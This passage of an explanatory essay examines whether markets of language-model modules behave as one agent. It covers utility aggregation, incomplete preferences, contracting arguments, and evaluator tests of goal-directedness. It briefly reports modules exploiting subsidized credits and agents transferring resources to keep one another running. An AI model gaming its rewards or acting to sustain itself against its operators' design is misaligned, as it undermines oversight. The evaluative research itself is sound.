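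When all members share an outcome, as when every module gains from the same contract, a weighted sum of their utilities is itself a utility function, but usually of a different type from theirs. Suppose two modules have constant degrees of caution, 0.2 and 0.8, on a standard scale where 0 means caring only about the average payoff. With equal weights, their sum has a caution of 0.5 when the shared reward is 1 and about 0.24 when it is 100. An evaluator who measured caution with small rewards and assumed it stayed constant would greatly overestimate the system's caution with large ones.

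### Choices that reverse over time

Modules that share an outcome may also discount later payoffs at different rates. A module with a discount factor of 0.5 values a payoff one step away at half its immediate value. Suppose one module has a factor of 0.5, another has 0.9, and the system chooses the option with the higher sum of their discounted values.

| Option | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.9 | Sum |
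|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13.5 one step later | 6.75 | 12.15 | 18.9 |
| 10 after ten steps | 0.010 | 3.487 | 3.50 |
| 13.5 after eleven steps | 0.007 | 4.236 | 4.24 |

The system chooses a payoff of 10 now over 13.5 one step later, but it chooses the 13.5 when both payoffs are ten steps further away. Neither module reverses its choice, since the impatient one always prefers the earlier payoff and the patient one always prefers the later one. But the impatient module assigns almost no value to payoffs ten steps away, so the patient module determines the distant choice almost alone.

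Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted sum of this kind becomes more patient about more distant choices if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. They extend the result to any smooth group utility function that ranks one option above another whenever every member does. If the members discount differently, such a group can be time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense only by following a single member's preferences. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, since it can produce cycles like the library committee's. In their laboratory experiments, people chose payments on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were less patient when one of the payments was immediate, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

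Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this definition of consistency combines two requirements, that the group sticks to its plans and that it judges the future in the same way whatever the date. They show that a group can stick to its plans if each member's weight shrinks over time in line with that member's discount factor. If the two modules start with equal weights, the patient one has about 99.7% of the total weight after ten steps. The system then chooses 13.5 over 10, as it planned at the start. Millner and Heal also point out that the laboratory planners made only one-off choices, so the experiments never tested whether anyone would abandon a plan.

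Their main example involves twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally between them. Ada spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. If the planner treats the original division as final, both twins can follow their plans. If the planner returns ten years later and divides the remaining money equally, she gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada and overturns the original plan.

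In a market of modules, credit balances can serve as the changing weights. An impatient module spends its credits early and has less influence later, so the system can keep to its plans without anyone adjusting the weights. An operator who regularly resets the balances would act like the returning planner and could bring the reversals back. An evaluator can check for reversals by recording what the system plans to choose at step ten, then offering it the same choice when step ten arrives. Offering "10 now or 13.5 next step" at both step zero and step ten isn't enough, because the two choices could differ even if the system keeps to its plans.

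### Why a market can resist exploitation without a utility function

People often argue that capable systems will have utility functions because outsiders can exploit systems that lack one. For example, a trader could use the library committee as a *money pump* by charging it a small fee for each step around its cycle of preferences, until it ended up where it began with less money.

Wentworth (2019) argues in *Why Subagents?* that a market can be safe from money pumps and still have no utility function. Each trade needs the consent of the modules involved, and a consistent module never agrees to a trade that makes it worse off, so no series of trades can return every module to its starting position minus a fee. The system with modules A and B breaks the weak axiom, but a trader can't exploit this by moving it from one basket to the other and back. Moving from A-rich to B-rich would require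 A to give up 60 credits, which A won't do without getting something in return.

Wentworth explains the missing utility function through incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In his example, two people share a pizza and must both approve any change to it. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each vetoes a swap away from their preferred topping, and the pair keeps whichever pizza it has. A chooser who liked both equally would instead swap whenever someone offered a small bonus.

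Wentworth argues that for any set of preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, some committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto would make the same choices. He gives each option one utility value per member, and the committee accepts a change only if no member's utility falls. The pizza example needs two members, and more complicated preferences may need more.

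In a market, the division of wealth among modules acts as a hidden state, meaning that it affects the system's choices but doesn't appear in its prices or totals. Two markets that look the same from outside may respond differently to an offer because different modules have become rich. Anyone who can read the ledger's balances can see this state. Once the evaluator counts "A-rich" and "B-rich" as different situations, the choices of the two baskets no longer contradict each other.

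Recording the balances still doesn't give the system one utility function. A vetoes any move from A-rich to B-rich, and B vetoes the reverse. The system isn't indifferent between the two divisions either. If it were, one extra credit for B would make it accept the B-rich division, but A would still veto the move.

Wentworth's argument assumes that each module has consistent preferences, but language-model modules may not. A module that agrees to a cycle of losing trades can go bankrupt even if every other module is careful. He also leaves open whether the result extends to choices with uncertain outcomes, which matters for a checker that bids before it knows whether a lawyer will accept the answer. Critics reply that capable modules would sign contracts to avoid vetoing changes that could benefit them all, which would give the system one utility function.

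### Modules that value only credits

The basket test is much easier to pass if modules want compute and data only to earn credits. Each module then buys another unit of compute whenever that unit will earn more than it costs. Suppose this is true of the first 25 units for module A and the first 20 for module B. The system buys 45 units whether A holds 90 credits and B holds 30 or the other way round. A single owner maximizing the two modules' joint profit would make the same purchases at those prices.

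This case also satisfies Jackson and Yariv's requirement if each module's utility rises in direct proportion to its credits. One more credit is then worth the same to every module, however many credits it already has. The modules must also be risk-neutral, valuing a sure 10 credits the same as an even chance of 20 or nothing.

Hayek-type designs seem to come close to this case, though this is an inference from their rules, not a published result. Modules in the Hayek machine have no goods to buy for their own sake, and they bid what they estimate a task is worth. If an evaluator swapped two modules' balances and both could still afford their bids, the same module would win and take the same action. This also holds for Economy of Minds during training, because its bids are fixed. It does not hold for Holland's design, where bids depend on strength.

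Even in the Hayek machine, wealth matters in some situations. A module can't bid more than it holds, so a poor module may lose to a less useful one. In the compute example, if 40 units were worth buying for A, it could buy all of them with 90 credits but only 30 with 30 credits. Wealth also affects the population over time, because rich modules create copies and poor ones are removed. A loss is therefore worse for a module close to removal than for a rich one, which may favour modules that become cautious when their balances are low.

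Competition does not necessarily remove all these differences. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, show that market selection favours firms that maximize profit, but that the market's long-run behaviour still differs from what models made up entirely of profit maximizers predict. They agree with Koopmans, who had argued that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximize profit, economists should "postulate that basis itself" instead of the profit maximization it sometimes produces. For a market of modules, this means modelling entry, bankruptcy and copying directly.

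### Wealth that gathers in one type of module

A system may also pass if nearly all the credits end up with modules of one type. The other modules may still have different preferences, but they have too few credits to affect the total.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study when this happens among consumers who trade over time. They prove that in a complete market, where traders can buy a claim that pays out in any future event they care about, survival depends only on consumers' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Other things being equal, the market favours consumers who start by treating the truth as possible and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Among these consumers, it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to learn.

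In a simple betting market, a module with accurate estimates can quickly gain most of the credits. Suppose lawyers accept 80% of answers, and two modules start with equal balances. One estimates the chance of acceptance at 80%, the other at 60%. Before each answer is judged, each module stakes its whole balance, dividing it between "accept" and "reject" according to its estimate. The modules then split the pot in proportion to how much each staked on the correct outcome. If lawyers accept 80 of the next 100 answers, the accurate module ends up with about 9,400 times as many credits as the other.

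Differences in patience have a similar effect. If the modules with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 have logarithmic utility for spending and can trade freely over time, the ratio of the patient module's spending to the other's grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, or about 357 over ten steps. The ratio of Millner and Heal's weights grows by the same factor over that period.

In a complete market, this selection depends on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, but not on other tastes. If A and B are equally patient and have equally accurate beliefs, the theorem gives no reason to expect either of them to disappear. A's preference for compute and B's preference for data could then both last, and the system would continue to fail the basket test.

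Real module markets are also unlikely to be complete. For example, the checker in the lease system can't buy insurance against a rejected answer. Blume and Easley show that their result can fail in incomplete markets, where differences in consumers' payoff functions can affect who survives. In a separate study of asset prices, they add that the conditions identified in this line of work are necessary but not sufficient for a trader to survive. New modules can also keep wealth from concentrating, and the finance test of Economy of Minds produced two large families of specialists rather than one.

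### Modules with preferences from training

Language-model modules may have preferences that don't come from the market. Suppose training has given a checker a preference for thorough answers, and it pays for a second reading of each lease even though lawyers accept just as many answers without one. It can rarely afford this with a balance of 10 credits, but does it every time with 100. Two copies of the system with the same total credits may therefore buy different amounts of reading, depending on the checker's balance. Competition will remove the checker only if a cheaper rival appears, and the rival may have the same preference if the operator built it from the same language model.

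That last possibility could lead to a misleading pass. If every module had the same preference for thoroughness and spent the same share of its credits on it at every level of wealth, the system would meet Gorman's condition. Its choices would fit one utility function, but that function would include thoroughness as well as credits, even though the payer had never rewarded thoroughness.

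## Judging whether contracts between modules would give the system one set of preferences

Modules with conflicting preferences might still come to act on one utility function if they can sign contracts with each other. In Wentworth's account, a market lacks a utility function because each module can veto changes that hurt it. But a module could give up a veto in return for something it wants more. An evaluator therefore needs to know which contracts the modules could sign and whether they would.

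### Two offers worth accepting together

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection in a dialogue with Wentworth that he published in 2023. Both agreed that outsiders can't money-pump a market of careful traders. Soares also requires that capable traders never pass up a certain gain. He and Wentworth discussed a market in which two traders, Alice and Bob, receive two offers.

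| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | loses 1 pepper | gains 2 mushrooms |
| Second offer | gains 3 peppers | loses 2 mushrooms |
| Alice passes a pepper to Bob | loses 1 pepper | gains 1 pepper |
| Total | gains 1 pepper | gains 1 pepper |

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses both. Wentworth took such refusals to show that a group of agents is not itself an agent. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers and share the peppers.

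That deal requires a payment outside the market's normal prices. Soares expects traders to fight for ways to make such payments, but he gives another case that doesn't need them. Suppose the market will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, each gains about $500,000 on average. The unlucky trader has to pay $1 and gets nothing back, so the agreement works only if both will keep it after learning who has lost.

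Soares concedes that the traders' utility functions don't determine how they should split a gain. Alice could keep 1.9 of the 2 spare peppers and Bob would still be better off, so the traders also need some shared idea of a fair split. So even an evaluator who knew every module's preferences couldn't work out which utility function the contracts would produce.

### From vetoes to a utility function

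Soares persuaded Wentworth, at least about highly capable traders. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) then sketched a proof that such traders would sign contracts until the group had a utility function. In its example, David and John share one pizza and rate the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
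| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David can occasionally swap their pizza for another, but only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They also veto the reverse swaps, so the pair doesn't rank anchovy against either mushroom or pepperoni.

In this pattern, which Wentworth and Lorell call *strong incompleteness*, the group prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. No utility function fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant a tie, anchovy would need the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni needs a higher number than mushroom. The compute-and-data market has the same problem with its A-rich and B-rich divisions.

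In the contract, John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these promises let the pair move from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. But the contract can harm one of them if his promise applies far more often than the other's.

Suppose that on 20 of 100 evenings the pair starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They can make only one swap per evening.

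| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both always waive their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| John always waives, David waives with a 1-in-4 chance | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

David would reject the second contract. The third suits both men because it leaves the average number of anchovy evenings at 80 and replaces 20 mushroom evenings with pepperoni ones.

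To find suitable odds, the pair first works out how often they would have anchovy if both men always waived their vetoes. Here it would fall from 80 evenings to 20, so David should waive less often. If he waives with probability *q* and John still always waives, they have anchovy on 20 + 80(1 − *q*) evenings, which equals 80 when *q* is one quarter. If anchovy had become more common instead, John would waive less often. The frequency of anchovy changes smoothly with the probability of waiving, so some probability always restores the original frequency.

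In *Why Not Subagents?*, the pair makes the random draw once, when it signs the contract. There is a one in four chance that David gives up his veto for good, and the pair then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Otherwise only John gives up his veto, and the pair treats anchovy and pepperoni as tied. A utility function fits either result. But if only John gives up his veto, he eats anchovy every evening and his total is 100, less than the 120 he would have had without a contract. He signed because his expected total was 140, but after losing the draw he would want to withdraw.

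Wentworth and Lorell complete the proof by showing that preferences without strong incompleteness always fit a utility function. They group together outcomes that have no ranking between them. If one outcome in a group is preferred to an outcome in another, every outcome in the first group must be preferred to every outcome in the second, because any exception would recreate the anchovy pattern or rank two outcomes within the same group. Numbering the groups from worst to best then gives a utility function.

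Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the group can always find a contract that improves on them. Contracting stops only when the group has a utility function or when bargaining fails. They add that if real markets have not reached this point, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

Even if the proof holds, a contracted system might not pass the basket test. Soares argued that a market's preferences cover who holds which goods as well as the total amounts. An A-rich copy and a B-rich copy would also start bargaining from different positions, so they could end up with different utility functions. The evaluator should therefore test a single copy with different offers once its modules' contracts are in place.

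### What the modules have to foresee

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several gaps in it. One is that David and John judge each swap only by the pizza it gives them now, but sign a contract for the sake of later swaps. It would be odd for modules to be short-sighted when trading and far-sighted when contracting. This makes more sense if someone else does the planning, such as a designer who sets the modules' preferences in advance.

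Modules that always plan ahead would value a pizza partly for what they could get for it later. If many vegetarians will trade sausage for mushroom, mushroom becomes worth holding. It loses that value as the evening runs out or as the vegetarians leave. The contract therefore has to specify how the modules will respond to new information, which makes it much harder to write.

The modules may also disagree about which offers are likely. On the ratings above, both men gain only if David gives way between half as often and twice as often as John does. Suppose John expects 80 mushroom evenings and 20 anchovy ones, while David expects the reverse. John will sign only if David's probability of waiving is more than twice John's, but David will sign only if it is less than half of John's, so no pair of probabilities satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a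 deal possible, since people who disagree about the future can often find a bet that both like, but that requires another contract.

Wentworth also doubts that the argument applies to markets of weak modules. In the dialogue, he joked that the argument would never persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to trade energy on the side. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth still questions whether an intelligence that began as a market of weak modules would choose to change itself this way as it grew more capable, because the individual modules might never improve. Modules that can't recognize a missed deal would have no reason to negotiate for it.

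### Avoiding bad outcomes with incomplete preferences

The proof treats contracts as the remedy for missed gains, but there may be others. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that rational preferences must be complete, citing cases where gaps in preferences lead to bad series of trades. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that such cases rest on a further assumption about how the agent chooses, which he thinks is probably false. The question matters to Thornley because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that neither resist nor seek being switched off.

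Thornley proposes that an agent reject any series of trades if another available series would be at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. Suppose an agent with both men's ratings holds mushroom and knows that it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni. It avoids the bad outcome of keeping mushroom, because both ratings put pepperoni higher. Its preferences remain incomplete, because it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni and may stop at either.

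Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which offers will come next. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. If an agent that takes anchovy has a 50% chance of then being offered pepperoni, it is choosing between mushroom for sure and a gamble that ends in anchovy or pepperoni. It may have no preference between the two, in which case neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

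Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this reply into a set of theorems. At each step, his agent lists the plans it finds acceptable and discards any that were clearly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier step. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

Petersen also considers whether a long series of choices would gradually complete the agent's preferences. He argues that it would not if the agent knows all the options that might arise. Unexpected options may close some gaps, but he proves a limit on how many if the agent can sort its options into classes and rank them only within each class. Mushroom and pepperoni would form one class and anchovy another. At least one option from each class then remains open, so the agent can still choose freely between pepperoni and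 anchovy.

Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent picks one plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, which is what matters to anyone watching it. Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

An evaluator can use fresh copies of a system to test whether it is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. If some copies take anchovy and others take pepperoni, she can add a small bonus to the pepperoni. An indifferent system would now always take the pepperoni, while one that can't compare the two would still sometimes take the anchovy. She should also let the system answer "no preference". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a choice between options that can't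 be compared can make a fully rational chooser look less than rational.

These replies weaken the claim that every capable system must have a utility function, but they help less with a market because Thornley and Petersen describe one agent that can follow a whole plan. In a market, John has to accept anchovy first and then rely on David to allow pepperoni. He won't do that without a promise, so the modules need a contract even to follow Thornley's rule. That contract could be limited to this one series of swaps, leaving the group's other preferences incomplete. Petersen said that collusion would be the first major obstacle to building an agent with preference gaps out of smaller agents.

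Thornley also accepts that his rule gives an agent no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni doesn't mind acquiring one. A modest payment from outside, or a small change in training, could therefore complete a system's preferences even if the system had no need to complete them.

### Ranking gambles when the outcomes have no ranking

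David and John's contract is a gamble, so the argument also depends on how a group with incomplete preferences compares gambles. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, show how hard this is with two people who might each become an artist or a banker, where neither life is better than the other. A fair coin decides between two results in each lottery:

- In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which.
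- In the second, heads makes both people slightly happier artists, and tails makes both bankers.

The second lottery is better for each person, because it gives them the same chance of being an artist as the first and the artist's life is slightly better. But no result of the second lottery is better than any result of the first, because each comparison sets artists' lives against bankers' lives. Someone who thinks the two careers can't be compared therefore has to reject either the principle that a lottery is better if it gives everyone better prospects, or the principle that a lottery can be better only if at least one of its results is better than some result of the alternative.

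Tarsney and colleagues use this conflict to argue against incomparability. They add that people who still believe in incomparability would most naturally give up the second principle. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for a related conclusion about a single chooser, that the overall chances of good outcomes should decide between gambles. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two prizes goes in the left-hand box and which goes in the right-hand box, and the chooser has no preference between the prizes. Someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. On this view the chooser should take the left-hand box, even though its prize plus the dollar may be no better than the other prize, whichever way the coin fell.

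Both works are about what is better or rational, not what modules will do. They support signing randomized contracts that improve each module's prospects. But a group can rank gambles by whether they improve each member's prospects and still leave many outcomes unranked, so this doesn't establish the final step to a utility function.

### Private information

Wentworth and Lorell note that their process can stop early if bargaining breaks down. Economists have shown that some breakdown is unavoidable when traders hide how much they value things. Suppose the reader module holds a searchable index of old leases. The index is worth 4 credits to the reader and 6 to the solver, so both would gain from a sale at 5. But neither knows the other's figure. If the reader claims the index is worth 5.5 and the solver claims only 5, they won't trade.

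Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no trading procedure can prevent every such failure under these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer are bargaining over a single object.
- Each knows only its own valuation, and neither valuation gives any information about the other.
- Either party might turn out to value the object more.
- Both value money at a constant rate and can refuse to take part.
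- No outsider adds money.

Suppose the solver pays the reader's stated figure and the reader receives the solver's stated figure, with a sale only if the solver's is higher. A module's own statement then affects whether the sale happens but not what it pays or receives, so neither gains by lying. Here the solver pays 4 credits and the reader receives 6, so someone else must supply the missing 2. By the theorem, no other procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy either. An operator could provide one, but this would create credits from nothing, the sort that the Hayek machine's modules learned to exploit.

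Private information affects the pizza contract too. John and David both gain from a wide range of odds, but each can get better odds by exaggerating how much he hates the other's topping. If both exaggerate enough, no odds will satisfy them both. Soares's pepper deal is safer because each trader can see that it will end up with one more pepper, so the traders can disagree only about how to divide the gain.

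The theorem doesn't imply that most trades fail. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price, which can't respond to what the traders know, loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. For example, if cost and value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 credits, a fixed price of 5 loses only a quarter of the possible gains.

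Modules may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Copies of one language model probably value many things alike, so a module can learn something about another's valuation from its own. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook section, notes that the result depends on how information is distributed and can fail for goods that can be divided into any quantity, as compute nearly can. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption that money has a constant value and finds natural examples in which efficient trade is possible. Packages of offers like Soares's are harder to analyse. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two agents negotiating over two assets and need three numbers to describe each agent's private information.

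Private information is therefore a reason to expect that modules will fail to make some contracts, which would leave some gaps in the system's preferences. Those gaps could still be small enough that one utility function predicts most of what the system does.

### Checking a real system

An evaluator can use four questions to judge whether a system's modules could complete the system's preferences by making contracts with each other. The answers below for modules with fixed bids assume a design like Economy of Minds. The answers for modules that negotiate depend on which tools the operator provides.

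| Question | What to look for | Modules with fixed bids | Language-model modules that negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can modules commit? | Promises that hold after one side has lost out | No, they have no way to make a promise | Only if software enforces promises or breaking them is costly |
| Can they pay outside the auction? | Transfers that no winning bid explains | No, the rules set every payment | Yes, if they can send credits directly |
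| Can they observe what the others want? | Access to other modules' prompts, balances and past choices | Only through bids, which average over many jobs | In part, but modules can bluff |
| Do they agree on the odds? | Similar forecasts of future offers | They have no means of comparing forecasts | More likely if they share a model and the same records |

Modules with fixed bids can't sign the contracts that the proof requires, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to form a single chooser by negotiating. They may still come close to one if they all value only credits, as the previous section explained.

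The system could also reach the same result without negotiation. A single module that held both Alice's and Bob's goods would accept both offers and gain 2 peppers. If such a module appeared by mutation, it could outcompete a pair that kept refusing. Selection would then have the same effect as a contract, but only for deals that came up often enough to affect which modules survived. The larger module might also fail to win. In the finance test of Economy of Minds, a module with every tool did not displace the specialists.

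**Negotiating modules.** The evaluator can present Soares's two offers to the modules. In the lease system, the first offer might take 1 credit from the reader and give the solver 2 units of data. The second might give the reader 3 credits and take 2 units of data from the solver. She announces both offers in advance and lets the modules exchange messages. She then repeats the test without direct credit transfers, and again with a delay before the second offer.

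If the system accepts both offers only when transfers are possible, its acceptance depends on side payments. If the reader accepts the first offer and the solver then refuses the second, the modules can negotiate but can't commit. If the modules fail to accept both offers even with transfers and enforced promises, the evaluator can find out what information was missing by showing each module the other's valuations, and then giving both the same forecast of future offers.

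Contracts that work for two offers may not cover everything the system might face. A complete set of promises could be very large, and a utility function that fits them may be too hard to use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute the best choices in a reasonable time. An agent with such a function can only approximate them.

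Contracts also bind only the modules that sign them. If David went bankrupt and a newcomer took his place, John would have given up his veto on anchovy and might get nothing in return. The evaluator should check whether a module's successors inherit its promises. If they don't, she has to repeat the test whenever new modules replace old ones.

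## Measuring whether the system adapts its means to an end

A market of modules can be goal-directed even if it fails the basket test and has no way to make contracts. The delivery firm whose depots value an hour differently still delivers its parcels when a road floods. An evaluator can test for this by changing something in the system's surroundings and checking whether its behaviour changes in a way that keeps producing the same result. This test doesn't require assuming that the system contains a utility function.

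### A causal definition of an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

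Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. If the experimenters reverse the odds for the cheese and give the mouse time to learn this, it will start choosing left.

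A further test distinguishes ends from means. If the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

An evaluator could test whether the lease system pursues lawyers' clicks on "accept" for their own sake or only for the credits. First she has the office release 10 credits for every answer, accepted or not. Then she asks the lawyers to accept only answers that quote the relevant clause. If the system starts quoting clauses, although this earns it no extra credits, it pursues clicks for their own sake. She needs the second step because the system might keep its old habits after the first one simply because nothing penalizes them.

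The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a furnace so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps closing the same switch, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains an AI system as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. A market that is still trading might therefore pass the test while a frozen copy of it fails. If the operator rewrites prompts after each failure, the operator is part of the system that adapted.

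The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the critic forecasts the reward for each action and the actor takes the action with the highest forecast. A detailed model contains two agents: the critic, which aims for accurate forecasts, and the actor, which aims for high ones. A coarser model contains a single agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. A solver module that responds only to the checker's bids is much like the actor.

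Their method can also count two agents as one. When a human and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It might do the same for a market whose operator gave every module an equal share of the total income. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole adapts towards an end, but weaker evidence that it is only one agent.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts the system's choices

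MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can reasonably attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

> MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | what the system observes) − log(1/k) ) ]

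π is how the system actually chooses, *U* is the utility function under test, and *D* is a decision with *k* options. The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Each *m* is a model of a chooser that achieves a certain average utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula takes the score of the model that best predicts the system's choices and subtracts the score for guessing at random.

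With natural logarithms, the score is in nats. A system that chooses at random scores 0, and the highest possible score for one choice between two options is about 0.69. In the paper's example, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

Suppose a payer rewards short answers but not full ones, and a market gives short answers 90% of the time. The best model also predicts short answers 90% of the time, so the score for the goal of earning payment is

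> 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

This score can't show whether the system is pursuing credits or the steps that lead to them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a result only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the best-fitting goal about the step as for the best-fitting goal about the result. If answers affect credits only through clicks, the lease system will score at least as high for clicks as for credits. The evaluator still needs the test that breaks the link between clicks and credits.

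### Reversing the payment rule

Now suppose the payer starts rewarding full answers instead. A system with frozen bids, balances and modules still gives short answers 90% of the time, so it earns payment on only 10% of jobs. Its MEG under the new rule is still 0.37, because MEG measures predictability, and a system that reliably misses a goal is as predictable as one that reliably reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give −0.37.

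The frozen system scores 0 if the evaluator combines both rules into one test and lets the models' choices depend on which rule applies. If each rule covers half the jobs, the system earns payment half the time, so the goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss.

| System | Old rule | New rule | New rule, signed version | Both rules, half the jobs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0 |
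| Live market, once it has adapted | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Each rule must cover the same number of jobs. If the old rule covered 80% of the jobs, the frozen system would be paid for 74% of all jobs and score 0.12 without adapting.

A live market takes time to adapt. Suppose the module that writes short answers holds 60 credits and bids 6 for each job. Under the new rule it loses 6 credits whenever it wins, so it runs out after ten wins. A module that writes full answers can then take over. This can happen even if no module changes its bid, because bankruptcies and newcomers change which bids are in the auction. With 600 credits, the old module could last a hundred wins. The evaluator should therefore wait for the market to settle before she scores it, and she can use the ledger to estimate roughly how long that will take.

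The published test scores for Economy of Minds don't measure whether the system adapts its means to an end, because Qi and colleagues switch off payments during testing. Reversing the reward then would not change the system's choices, so an evaluator would have to reverse it during training.

A system may also fail to switch because none of its modules can write a good full answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for this. The method first measures what a language model can do in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. For a market, the evaluator could ask each module for a full answer before she changes the rule.

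### Four interventions to run

Reversing the payment rule tests whether payment guides the system's choices, but not whether the system can find a new way to earn the same payment. The evaluator should run the interventions below on separate copies of the system and keep an untouched copy for comparison. A script should apply the payment rule instead of real lawyers, who might change their behaviour during the test.

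| Intervention | Example | If income recovers | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the payment rule | Reward full answers instead of short ones | Payment guides the system's choices | The choices are fixed, the market needs more time, or no module can do the new work |
| Block the usual route to payment | Turn off the reader's search tool | The system can reach the same end by other means | The system follows a routine that used to pay, or has no other route |
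| Reset the balances | Give every module 20 credits | The system's success doesn't depend on the old division of wealth | The old division kept useful modules in control |
| Remove the richest modules | Delete the three with the most credits | The rest of the market can replace them | The system's success depended on those modules |

After a reset, the timing of any change in income matters as much as the final income. If income stays the same, the system's behaviour probably comes from the modules' prompts and bids, regardless of who holds the credits. If income falls and then recovers as credits move, trading has restored it, which is better evidence that the market itself adapts. When the evaluator removes the three richest modules, she should also remove three random modules from another copy, since losing any three might lower income.

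In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran similar interventions on economies of six language-model agents. The agents earned "energy" by solving security puzzles, spent it on each call to their language model, and stopped when they ran out. They could also transfer energy and elect an agent to assign the puzzles. In four of these economies, Zhang and Shang removed the effect of running out but kept the balances visible. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched economies to 1, and transfers to agents with low balances fell from 12 to 0. This suggests that the agents had mainly used transfers to keep one another running.

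The agents kept competing over the puzzles, with 89 contested elections, even though the energy they earned from them no longer had any use. They may have valued the work itself or followed habits from their training. Removing the instruction to survive, by contrast, barely changed the support for agents with low balances. These comparisons are small, and the economies used elections instead of auctions, so they are more useful as examples of how to run such a test than as predictions of how a price-coordinated system would respond.

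### Looking for structure beyond the individual modules

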